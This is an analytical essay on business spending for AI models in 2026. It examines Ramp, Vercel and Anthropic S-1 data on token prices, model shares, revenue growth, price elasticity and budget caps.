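Ramp found that in about a month Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models.

Dividing a model's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the company's average:

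Fable 5: 11.4 ÷ 6 = 1.90 times Anthropic's average

Anthropic's other models: 88.6 ÷ 94 = 0.94 times the average

Fable tokens therefore cost businesses about twice as much as other Anthropic tokens. The gap should have been wider if firms had mostly been buying Anthropic's smaller models, which are cheaper than Opus. Either Opus made up most of the other tokens, or Fable's buyers made better use of the cache than buyers of other models.

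By the same calculation, Sol's tokens cost about 10% less than OpenAI's other tokens, although its list price was twice that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra. Sol's customers may have been running coding agents, whose input is mostly billed at the cheap cached rate. Some of the other tokens may also have come from older, expensive models.

Ramp gives Fable's price as roughly $10 per million tokens, which is the list price for input. Businesses paid far less on average. Ramp figures reported by Roytburg imply an average Anthropic price of about $1.15 on 1 August, and 1.9 times that is about $2.20. A heavily cached workload would cost about that much. The average is $2.30 if 90% of the tokens are cache reads at $1 per million, 9% are new input and 1% are output.

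The shares also limit how much Fable 5 can have added to spending. It raised spending on Anthropic's tokens by about 6% if each Fable token replaced one average-priced token from Anthropic's other models, and by about 13% if Fable's tokens replaced nothing. The increase could be below 6% if Fable needed fewer tokens for the same work. Total AI spending would have risen by less than spending on Anthropic's tokens if some of the work moved from OpenAI's models.

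The Fable figures come from software that firms use to manage their token spending, which records daily use. Ramp counts AI customers using a different dataset, the Ramp AI Index, which is built from payments by more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The firms using the software are slightly more technical than those in the index, so Ramp thinks Fable's real share was probably lower.

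A few very large buyers also account for much of any total. The median business in Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) spends $2,246 a month on tokens, while the mean is $140,842, about 63 times as much. The 6% could therefore mean that many firms used Fable 5 a little, or that a handful used it heavily and the rest didn't use it at all.

### Did Fable 5 reach a ceiling?

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable 5 had revealed "a new upper bound for how much businesses are willing to spend on AI". Fable was the best model on the market and the most expensive, with a list price about twice Sol's. Businesses mostly bought other models, and Kharazian inferred that the extra performance wasn't worth the price. On this view, AI companies can sell more expensive models only if they improve well beyond Fable and keep rivals from coming close, which is hard when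 open models are only a few months behind.

Fable did better against Sol than its share suggests. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, close to the price of Opus. Fable is a tier above Opus, and OpenAI had no equivalent in the GPT-5.6 range. It would be fairer to compare Sol's 25% with the combined share of Opus and Fable. Ramp estimates that Fable brought in about 75% as much money as Sol in July.

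Demand at a single price also can't show where the ceiling is. The 6% shows that some firms were willing to pay Fable's price for some of their work, and some buyers pay much more. In the data behind *State of AI*, GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens in late 2025, input and output combined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at just under $2, handled roughly 2,800 times as many tokens. Demand shrinks as the price rises, but it doesn't stop at a fixed limit. A limit on the price per token wouldn't limit total spending either, because a firm can buy more cheap tokens.

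PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care about the cost of finished work, which it defines as:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed to finish a task is one divided by that chance. A model that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. A business can therefore pay twice as much per attempt for the better model and spend the same per finished task.

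But this works only on difficult tasks. If the cheaper model succeeds more than half the time, a model at double the price will cost more per completed task even if it never fails, unless it uses fewer tokens or failures are expensive for other reasons, such as the time people spend checking. Firms mostly give AI work that it already does well. In Hua's study, for example, developers merged more than 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out. Buyers who chose carefully would therefore use Fable for a small share of their work, which is what Ramp found.

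Kharazian's evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that most business work in July 2026 didn't justify paying double for Fable. It doesn't show that firms would refuse to pay for a model that could do work no other model could.

One month is also a short test, because firms had little time to find new work for the model, and in the last week of July they could buy the new Opus 5 at half the price. Initial interest was stronger among the customers of Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a gateway that gives developers access to many AI models. In the four days before the suspension, they sent 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Developers often try a new model and then go back to the old one, so the later and lower figure from Ramp is probably a better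 guide to lasting demand, though it covers different firms.

By September Kharazian had softened the argument, telling Roytburg that "prices are relative to the other products available on the market". If so, the limit on what businesses will pay will change as cheaper models improve.

### The fall in effective prices

Token prices were falling long before Fable 5. Businesses paid about $10 per million tokens in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025, according to Ramp's *AI is getting cheaper*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the price peaked for 2026 at $1.15 in March and had fallen to $0.68 by early September. At the September price, a business would have to buy 69% more tokens to spend as much as it did at the March price.

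Launches of expensive models have only briefly interrupted the fall in average prices. The average price rose slightly when OpenAI released o1-preview in late 2024, then dropped again. OpenAI's own average also rose when Sol launched in July 2026 and later fell back. Roytburg reports a similar rise at Anthropic and links it to a Fable 5 launch in March, but Fable 5 did not launch then, so the rise either had another cause or came later. Anthropic's average may have risen in July, since it was about $1.15 on 1 August and its lowest level from June onwards was about 90 cents. Fable could explain only a small part of that increase, because with 6% of tokens at twice the price of the rest, it would have raised Anthropic's average by about 6%.

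Price cuts explain some of the decline since the summer. On 30 July OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, and that of Terra by 20%. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input before | Input after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
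| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $2.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | $1.20 |

Sol's price didn't change, but a Sol token went from costing five times as much as a Luna token to costing 25 times as much. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price. OpenAI kept subscription prices the same but made Terra and Luna use fewer credits, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

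The average also falls when customers change what they buy. YipitData, which sells spending data to investors, attributes the decline since late 2024 to price cuts, more caching and a move to cheap models that perform well. Kharazian has heard from businesses that set a cheaper model as the company-wide default. In Ramp's data, frontier models (the Opus, Fable and Sol families) fell from a peak of 53% of tokens in August to 45% in early September. Mid-range models such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet added the most volume.

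That drop in share doesn't prove that firms used frontier models less. The share would have fallen by just as much if frontier use had stayed the same while total use grew by 18%. Growth of that size in a month is plausible. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price fell another 21% in the month before 11 November, while October spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the two periods roughly match, businesses bought over 25% more tokens that month.

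Some of the new use is in work that doesn't need the best models. In October, customer support made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks support chatbots will mostly run on fast, cheap models, which lower the average price even if every engineer keeps using Opus.

The cost of a finished task can also fall by a different amount from the price of a token. Customers pay 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). They would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. The figure comes from a company promoting its own model, but it is consistent with Ramp's prices. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, October 2026)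 also lists models that need fewer tokens among the forces holding spending down.

### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

Frontier models have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. Ramp's frontier group, which by then included GPT-6 Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. The table compares each group's share of tokens with its share of spending, and the last column shows the implied price of its tokens relative to all other tokens in the same comparison.

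| Group | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, among Anthropic's models (Ramp, July) | 6% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, among OpenAI's models (Ramp, July) | 25% | 23% | 0.9 |
| Frontier models (Ramp, about September) | 45% | 67.7% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic (Vercel, June) | 32% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Open-weight models (Vercel, June) | 29% | just under 4% | 0.1 |

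The two frontier shares from Ramp may not cover exactly the same weeks, so the 2.6 is approximate.

Frontier models' share of token spending rose only slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%, and this could have happened without any extra use of them. If their share of tokens stayed the same, a fall of about 8% in the price of other models relative to frontier models would account for the rise. Total token spending grew by about 1% in October, with spending on frontier models up by nearly 4% and spending on all others down by between 4% and 5%. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms are giving up on expensive models, although a single month is weak evidence.

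Anthropic has also kept its prices well above OpenAI's. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to 48 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's fell 22% to 90 cents. If nearly all the tokens came from these two companies, the overall average price of 68 cents implies that OpenAI sold slightly more than half of them and Anthropic received about 63% of the spending. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI gained tokens by charging less.

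Anthropic's average is higher even though Opus 5 has the same input price as Sol, a similar model, and a lower output price. Anthropic's customers probably choose its top models more often, and it has nothing as cheap as Luna. Its higher average shows that many customers still want expensive models, but not that they would pay Anthropic more than OpenAI for the same quality.

The average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose by almost 20% in May, as spending grew more than twice as fast as volume. In June the average was flat. The price of closed frontier models rose by about 12%, but growth in open-weight models, from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, offset the increase. Vercel values all tokens at list prices, so smaller discounts can't explain the rise. Customers probably moved to more expensive models or used more output tokens. Fable 5 contributed little to the rise, because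 it wasn't on sale in May and was available for only a few days in June.

Vercel's and Ramp's figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because Vercel's predate the summer price cuts and cover developers running finished applications, while much of the spending in Ramp's data comes from engineering teams. The market also showed signs of a split by June. Roytburg reports that another price measure, Silicon Data's LLM Expenditure Index, had begun to fall, and that the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the fall to a divide between frontier AI for a few technology-heavy firms and "everyday" AI for the rest.

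YipitData's *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (2026) found no shift by small and medium-sized firms from the leading laboratories to open models, based on nearly 3,000 customers with about $3 billion of spending on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. But spending data can easily miss such a shift. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled nearly a third of tokens but received less than 4% of spending. A firm could therefore move a lot of easy work to an open model and hardly change how its spending was divided. The panel also leaves out what firms buy directly from AI companies or through other services. It is good evidence that the leading laboratories still get most of the money, but weak evidence about how firms divide their work among models.

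List prices for top models don't follow a single trend either. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 5, and that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025. The price gap between the most expensive and cheapest models is widening, and the average price customers pay depends mostly on how they divide their work between them.

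### How buyers respond to a price cut

Published estimates of how much more customers buy when AI prices fall (the price elasticity of demand) differ by a factor of more than 15, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI*, where a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The researchers plotted each model on OpenRouter by its price and total use, then drew a line through the points. The line is nearly flat, so they conclude that demand depends little on price. But the line compares models that also differ in quality, so it doesn't show how a model's use would change if its price changed. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet its use was about 55% higher because it was better at what its customers needed. The researchers say that they didn't try to analyse cause and effect.

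Demirer and colleagues found that accounting for model quality roughly doubled the apparent response to price. They compared open models on OpenRouter and got a price elasticity of 0.55 after adjusting for the date and for features such as speed. The elasticity rose to 1.08 when they also adjusted for the identity of the model. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, uses only differences between sellers in how the price of the same model changed.

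Even the preferred estimate is too imprecise to show whether a price cut raises or lowers a seller's revenue. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response to price may also not come from customers. Unless a user picks a seller, OpenRouter's software chooses one, partly on price, so a seller that cuts its price can gain traffic without any customer noticing.

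The table shows what each end of that interval would mean for Luna's 80% price cut, if the elasticity stayed constant over such a large change.

| Elasticity | Luna tokens after the cut | Spending on Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 3.0 times as many | −40% |
| 1.11 | 6.0 times as many | +19% |
| 1.54 | 11.9 times as many | +138% |

The estimate may not apply to Luna. It covers only open models, because closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold, and it includes customers who only switch sellers. When OpenAI cuts Luna's price, new users have to switch from another model or bring new work. Some will switch from Terra, and OpenAI will earn $1.20 per million output tokens from them instead of $12.

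On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and left the price of Sol, a related model, unchanged. Daily token counts for the three models before and after that date would show how much more Luna's use grew than Sol's. The difference would overstate the growth in total use if customers moved from Sol to Luna, so the analysis would also need each firm's total spending. So far, we know that OpenAI's share of tokens grew in the weeks after the cuts, and that Kharazian named Terra among the models driving the growth in volume, despite its smaller cut. This suggests buyers wanted a model that was good enough as well as cheap.

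Forkast reports that Anthropic later cut Fable 5's price for reading cached text by 75%, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, and left the prices of new input and output unchanged. Anthropic said this would save about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work done by agents. Those savings imply that cache reads had made up about a third of a typical Fable bill and as much as 60% of the bill for agents' work.

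The price cut reduced the extra cost of choosing Fable over Opus 5. Before it, each kind of Fable token cost twice as much as the Opus equivalent, so work that cost $50 on Opus cost $100 on Fable. The cut lowered the Fable bill to $75 for typical work, 50% more than on Opus, and to $55 for agents that rely most heavily on the cache, 10% more than on Opus. Cognition, which makes coding agents, responded by moving its Opus 5 traffic to Fable 5. If it uses as many tokens as before, it will pay Anthropic more in total despite the price cut.

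## AI budgets and AI company revenue before and after major releases

Unlike Ramp's figures, which cover only its own customers, Anthropic's accounts cover everyone who pays for Claude. The company disclosed them in detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must file before it can sell shares to the public. It filed the first version on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. News reports in October had put it at $16.8 billion.

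The table lists Anthropic's quarterly revenue alongside some of its releases. The figures for early 2026 and for 2025 as a whole come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Selected releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
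| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion | Opus 4.5 (November) |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | Opus 4.6 (5 February) |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9–12 June) |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | Fable 5 (back on 1 July), Opus 5 (24 July) |

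Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the two quarters after Opus 4.5 came out. It grew much more slowly in the third quarter, the first full quarter in which customers could buy Fable 5. This is partly because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Growth would have dropped to 59% even if Anthropic had added $6.8 billion again, but it added only $5.4 billion.

OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated by subtracting Anthropic's from the two companies' combined run-rate revenue. The combined figure was $30 billion at the start of 2026, including about $9 billion from Anthropic, and $105 billion in August, including at least $65 billion from Anthropic. That leaves OpenAI with about $21 billion in January and no more than $40 billion in August. OpenAI's revenue at most nearly doubled over that period, while Anthropic's grew at least sevenfold.

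OpenAI's best model had a higher ECI score than Anthropic's for much of that time, yet OpenAI gained less revenue than would be expected if revenue followed general scores. Customers were probably paying for something the index measures poorly, such as how well a model works inside a coding agent. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI also has a much larger consumer business, and a subscriber on a fixed fee pays no more when the model improves. By contrast, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on usage.

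### When Anthropic's growth slowed

Quarterly totals are too coarse to show when the slowdown happened. Anthropic has occasionally announced its run-rate revenue, and Willison (2026) collected several of these announcements. The table adds Futurum Group's figure for February and Sacra's estimates for July and October.

| Date in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Average monthly growth since previous figure |
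|---|---|---|
| Start of year | $9 billion | |
| 12 February | $14 billion | 37% |
| 6 April | $30 billion | 55% |
| May | $47 billion | about 40% |
| End of July | $65 billion | about 14% |
| End of October | $80 billion | 7% |

The growth rates are approximate because Anthropic tends to announce that revenue has passed a round number, and the calculation assumes it passed $47 billion in mid-May.

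Revenue grew fastest in the two months after Opus 4.6 came out, as we would expect if the model had raised spending. But it was already growing by more than a third each month before the release could have had much effect. Customers were also still responding to Opus 4.5 and to the price cut and Claude Code update that came with it, and we can't use these figures to separate those effects from that of Opus 4.6.

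Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed by the end of July, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, didn't start the slowdown. Growth then almost stopped. At a run rate of $65 billion, Anthropic would have earned about $5.4 billion in July, which leaves $11.5 billion for August and September together. That is an average run rate of about $69 billion, 6% above July's. If Sacra's October estimate is right, revenue then picked up again.

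### Weaker models, holidays, lower prices or less demand

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth to a temporary weakness in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

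The dates only partly support this explanation. Opus 4.8 came out during Anthropic's fastest-growing quarter, and Opus 4.7 came out before it. Astra was on sale for at most four weeks of the third quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in July, is a more plausible rival. But if customers had left Anthropic for better models, OpenAI should have gained many of them. In August, the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose by 0.34 percentage points to 43.8%, while OpenAI's share rose by only 0.09 points to 39.8%. However, these shares would not change if a firm kept paying both companies but moved most of its work to OpenAI.

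Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to model quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Holidays are a simpler explanation. Ramp notes that many engineers take time off in August, and that it has seen similar dips around November and December. This fits the weak August and September and the stronger October. The summer of 2025 gives less support, because Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. Much faster underlying growth may have hidden a seasonal dip, so that summer alone can't confirm or rule out the holiday explanation.

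Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%.

The $600 million leaves out some things that lower the effective price, such as customers moving to cheaper models. If the 22% fall in Anthropic's effective price that Ramp recorded during August applied to all Anthropic customers for the second half of the quarter, the same tokens would have brought in about $19 billion at the old price, and growth would have been 65%. This estimate overstates the effect, because customers would have bought fewer tokens at the old price, but it suggests that cheaper tokens had a larger effect than the $600 million alone.

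Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises another possibility, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. Anthropic's own spending is some evidence against this. In the third quarter, the company bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which cost significantly more than buying it under long contracts. Anthropic would have little reason to pay extra if it had too few customers, unless it needed the chips to train models.

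The slowdown also seems to have been concentrated among a few very large customers. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose by only about 6% in the third, while everyone else's rose by more than 60%. This is a rough calculation from rounded shares, and the five largest customers may not have been the same in both periods. Still, the other customers don't seem to have reached saturation.

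Lower effective prices and summer holidays therefore probably explain at least as much of the slowdown as weaker models do.

### The age of the models that bring in the money

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) cites the same figure as a sign that new models are key to growth.

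Upgrades alone could produce that figure with no growth at all. Suppose customers spend the same total every month, and each month they move 24% of what they still spend on older models to newer ones. After six months:

share still spent on older models = 0.76⁶ = 19%

The other 81% goes to models less than six months old, although nobody is spending more. If Anthropic changes the default model in its own apps, many customers switch without deciding to.

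At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, an older group of models would lose 78% of its share of revenue in six months, which suggests that 80% is an ordinary result in a market where buyers replace models quickly. The comparison with Anthropic's own range of models is loose, because most of the lost share goes to rival companies.

Anthropic's accounts give a lower limit on how much spending its new models diverted from older ones. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when few or none of the newer models were on sale. In the third quarter, older models earned at most 20% of revenue, or $3.4 billion. Spending on older models therefore fell by roughly $1.3 billion or more, while total revenue grew by $12.2 billion.

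Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the $12.2 billion depended on the new models. Without them, customers might have spent much of it on Opus 4.6, or taken their new work to OpenAI. In the second case, the new models would have been essential to Anthropic's revenue but added little to what organisations spent on AI overall. Lorica, more cautious than Azhar, concludes that each expensive generation has to create enough extra demand to justify its cost, because customers move so quickly to newer models.

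### What existing customers spend

Net revenue retention is more informative than model age because it tracks the same customers. A company usually calculates it by dividing what last year's customers pay now by what they paid then. At 100%, they spend the same as before, whichever models they use. Anthropic reported about 900% for September 2026, so its customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

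Over the same year, total revenue grew about twelvefold. If the 900% covers all customers and compares the same quarters, existing customers accounted for almost three quarters of third-quarter revenue, which is too large a share to come from customers who upgraded without spending more.

Better models did not necessarily cause the increase. Lorica points out that many customers started from a small base. A firm that went from spending $1,000 a month on a trial to $9,000 a month on one team's coding agents would have a retention rate of 900%. The figure also responds slowly. A customer who raised spending ninefold by June and then held it steady would still count as 900% in September, so a high annual rate is compatible with the weak summer.

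Customers can change their spending quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the third quarter. Lorica notes that many large customers can cut back without waiting for a long-term contract to expire. If a new model reduced the number of tokens they needed, Anthropic's revenue could fall within weeks.

Quarterly spending figures for customers who joined before a particular release would be a much better test. They would show whether the same firms spent more after switching to the new model, and whether firms that kept the old one increased their spending just as fast.

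### Spending per employee

Ramp reports monthly AI spending per employee for three groups of businesses. The October figures come from Kharazian.

| Group | Spending per employee, October 2026 | Change from September |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms (median) | about $10,200 | +9% |
| Top 10% of firms | $801 | roughly flat |
| Median firm | $16.32 | +6% |

At these rates, a ten-person start-up in the top group spends about $102,000 a month, more than the $81,600 a 5,000-person company would spend at the median rate. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. These businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so their spending may rise and fall together. A fall in venture funding could reduce their spending even as models improved.

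Changes in the top group's spending are hard to interpret because the group contains few firms and Ramp revises its estimates. Ramp's September report put the group's August spending at $7,205 per employee, down 9.7% from $7,976 in July. Ramp had first estimated July at about $7,400, then raised the figure when more transactions arrived. August was only about 3% below that first estimate. The most recent month will tend to look weak when late transactions are still missing.

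The next change is even larger. Spending rose 9% to $10,200 in October, which implies about $9,400 in September, 30% above the first estimate for August. Spending may have surged in September, as staff returned from holiday and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, or Ramp may have revised its August estimate upwards. If that revision was as large as July's, the August figure would be about $7,800, and September's would still be about 20% higher. Astra could have contributed to that increase, but so could a few firms entering or leaving the top group.

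### October, after GPT-6 Astra

Total AI spending in Ramp's data rose 1.65% from September to October, reaching a new peak. At that pace, it would grow by about 22% a year. October was the first full month in which most customers could buy GPT-6 Astra, if OpenAI widened access within days of the model's limited release on 3 September, as planned.

A 1.65% rise makes it unlikely that Astra set off a rapid increase in total spending among Ramp's customers, though Astra could still have had some effect. Falling token prices lowered bills over roughly the same month. If total spending would otherwise have dropped by 5%, for example, something raised it to about 7% above that lower level. Some firms had probably also started paying for Astra in September, which would have raised spending in the month that Ramp used for comparison. Others would still have been testing it.

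The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, and Anthropic's share rose to 44.8%. OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6%, so Astra didn't bring it a noticeable increase in paying businesses either, though spending on OpenAI's tokens rose slightly.

Ramp's estimate that spending on Anthropic's tokens grew 0.5% in October looks low compared with Sacra's estimates, which imply growth of about 7% a month between July and October. Most of the increase may have come in September, or Sacra's estimate may be too high. Ramp may also miss many purchases. Lorica reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude purchases made there may appear as part of a firm's cloud bill, so its payment records may not identify them as AI spending.

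### Engineering, customer support and weekends

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their spending has fallen from its summer peak even though they use more AI, which happens when prices fall faster than use grows. Frontier models have improved most clearly at engineering work, so if capability jumps always raised spending, engineering spending should rise first.

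Most of the recent growth came from customer support, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If total classified spending didn't change over those four months, spending by all other departments would have fallen by about 13%. The total would have had to grow by 14% for those departments' spending to stay the same.

The change in customer support spending seems more likely to have come from improvements in cheap models, or from price cuts on models that were already good enough, than from a sudden need for the best models on the market. A better frontier model may have contributed indirectly, since AI companies often use what they learn from their best models to improve cheaper ones. Because a few firms account for most of the spending, one or two large chatbot launches could also explain much of the change.

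Weekend use is a rough test of whether firms are buying work that AI does without supervision. Agents that ran continuously would use the same number of tokens every day, so Sunday would account for one seventh of the week's tokens, or 14.3%. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) report that Sunday's share among Ramp's businesses fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

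The size of the autonomous share depends on how much people would use AI on Sundays without any autonomous agents. Call Sunday's share of ordinary, supervised use h. Then:

autonomous share = (Sunday's actual share − h) ÷ (14.3% − h)

If people do 6.5% of their AI use on Sundays, the same as the Sunday share of card transactions, the autonomous share in the third quarter was about zero. But card transactions include weekend spending on restaurants and travel, so the Sunday share of office workers' AI use may be lower. If it is only 4%, autonomous agents could account for about 22% of all tokens. The calculation also misses agents that work overnight from Monday to Friday, and agents that employees start on Friday if they finish before Sunday.

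The fall in Sunday's share is harder to dismiss. Autonomous use may have grown, but supervised weekday use evidently grew faster. Models became able to complete much longer software tasks over that year, yet businesses mainly bought more help for people at work. That limits how quickly spending can grow, because employees have limited time to give agents tasks and check the results.

### Budgets that ran out

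Firms had trouble predicting even this supervised use. Uber spent its annual budget for coding agents in four months, a pace that would have tripled its planned spending for the year. It later set a cap of $1,500 per employee per month, which is more than 90 times what the median firm on Ramp spends per employee but about 15% of what firms in the top 1% spend.

A cap can reduce the bill sharply even if most employees never reach it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 use $5,000 of AI a month and 900 use $500:

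before the cap: 100 × $5,000 + 900 × $500 = $950,000

after a $1,500 cap: 100 × $1,500 + 900 × $500 = $600,000

The cap cuts the bill by 37%, although it affects only 100 of the 1,000 engineers. If a better model then leads the other 900 to double their use, the bill rises to $1.05 million, because even doubled, their use stays below the cap. The cap limits only the heaviest users, who are probably the quickest to find uses for a new model.

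Setting a cheaper model as the default has a similar effect without limiting use. Sacra lists Sonnet 5.5 at half the price of Opus 5.5 for both input and output. A firm that moved 60% of its Opus tokens to Sonnet would pay 30% less for all the work it had been doing on Opus, if that work took the same number of tokens.

These limits may also have contributed to Anthropic's slowdown. If Uber's budget started in January, it ran out around the end of April, shortly before Anthropic's monthly growth began to fall. One company's budget can't explain a change of that size, but most of the companies that Huang and colleagues interviewed had set hard limits too. Comparing Anthropic's revenue from customers with and without hard limits would show how much the limits mattered. If they were the main cause, spending at companies with limits should have flattened in the summer and should rise again when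 those companies set new budgets, even if no better model comes out.
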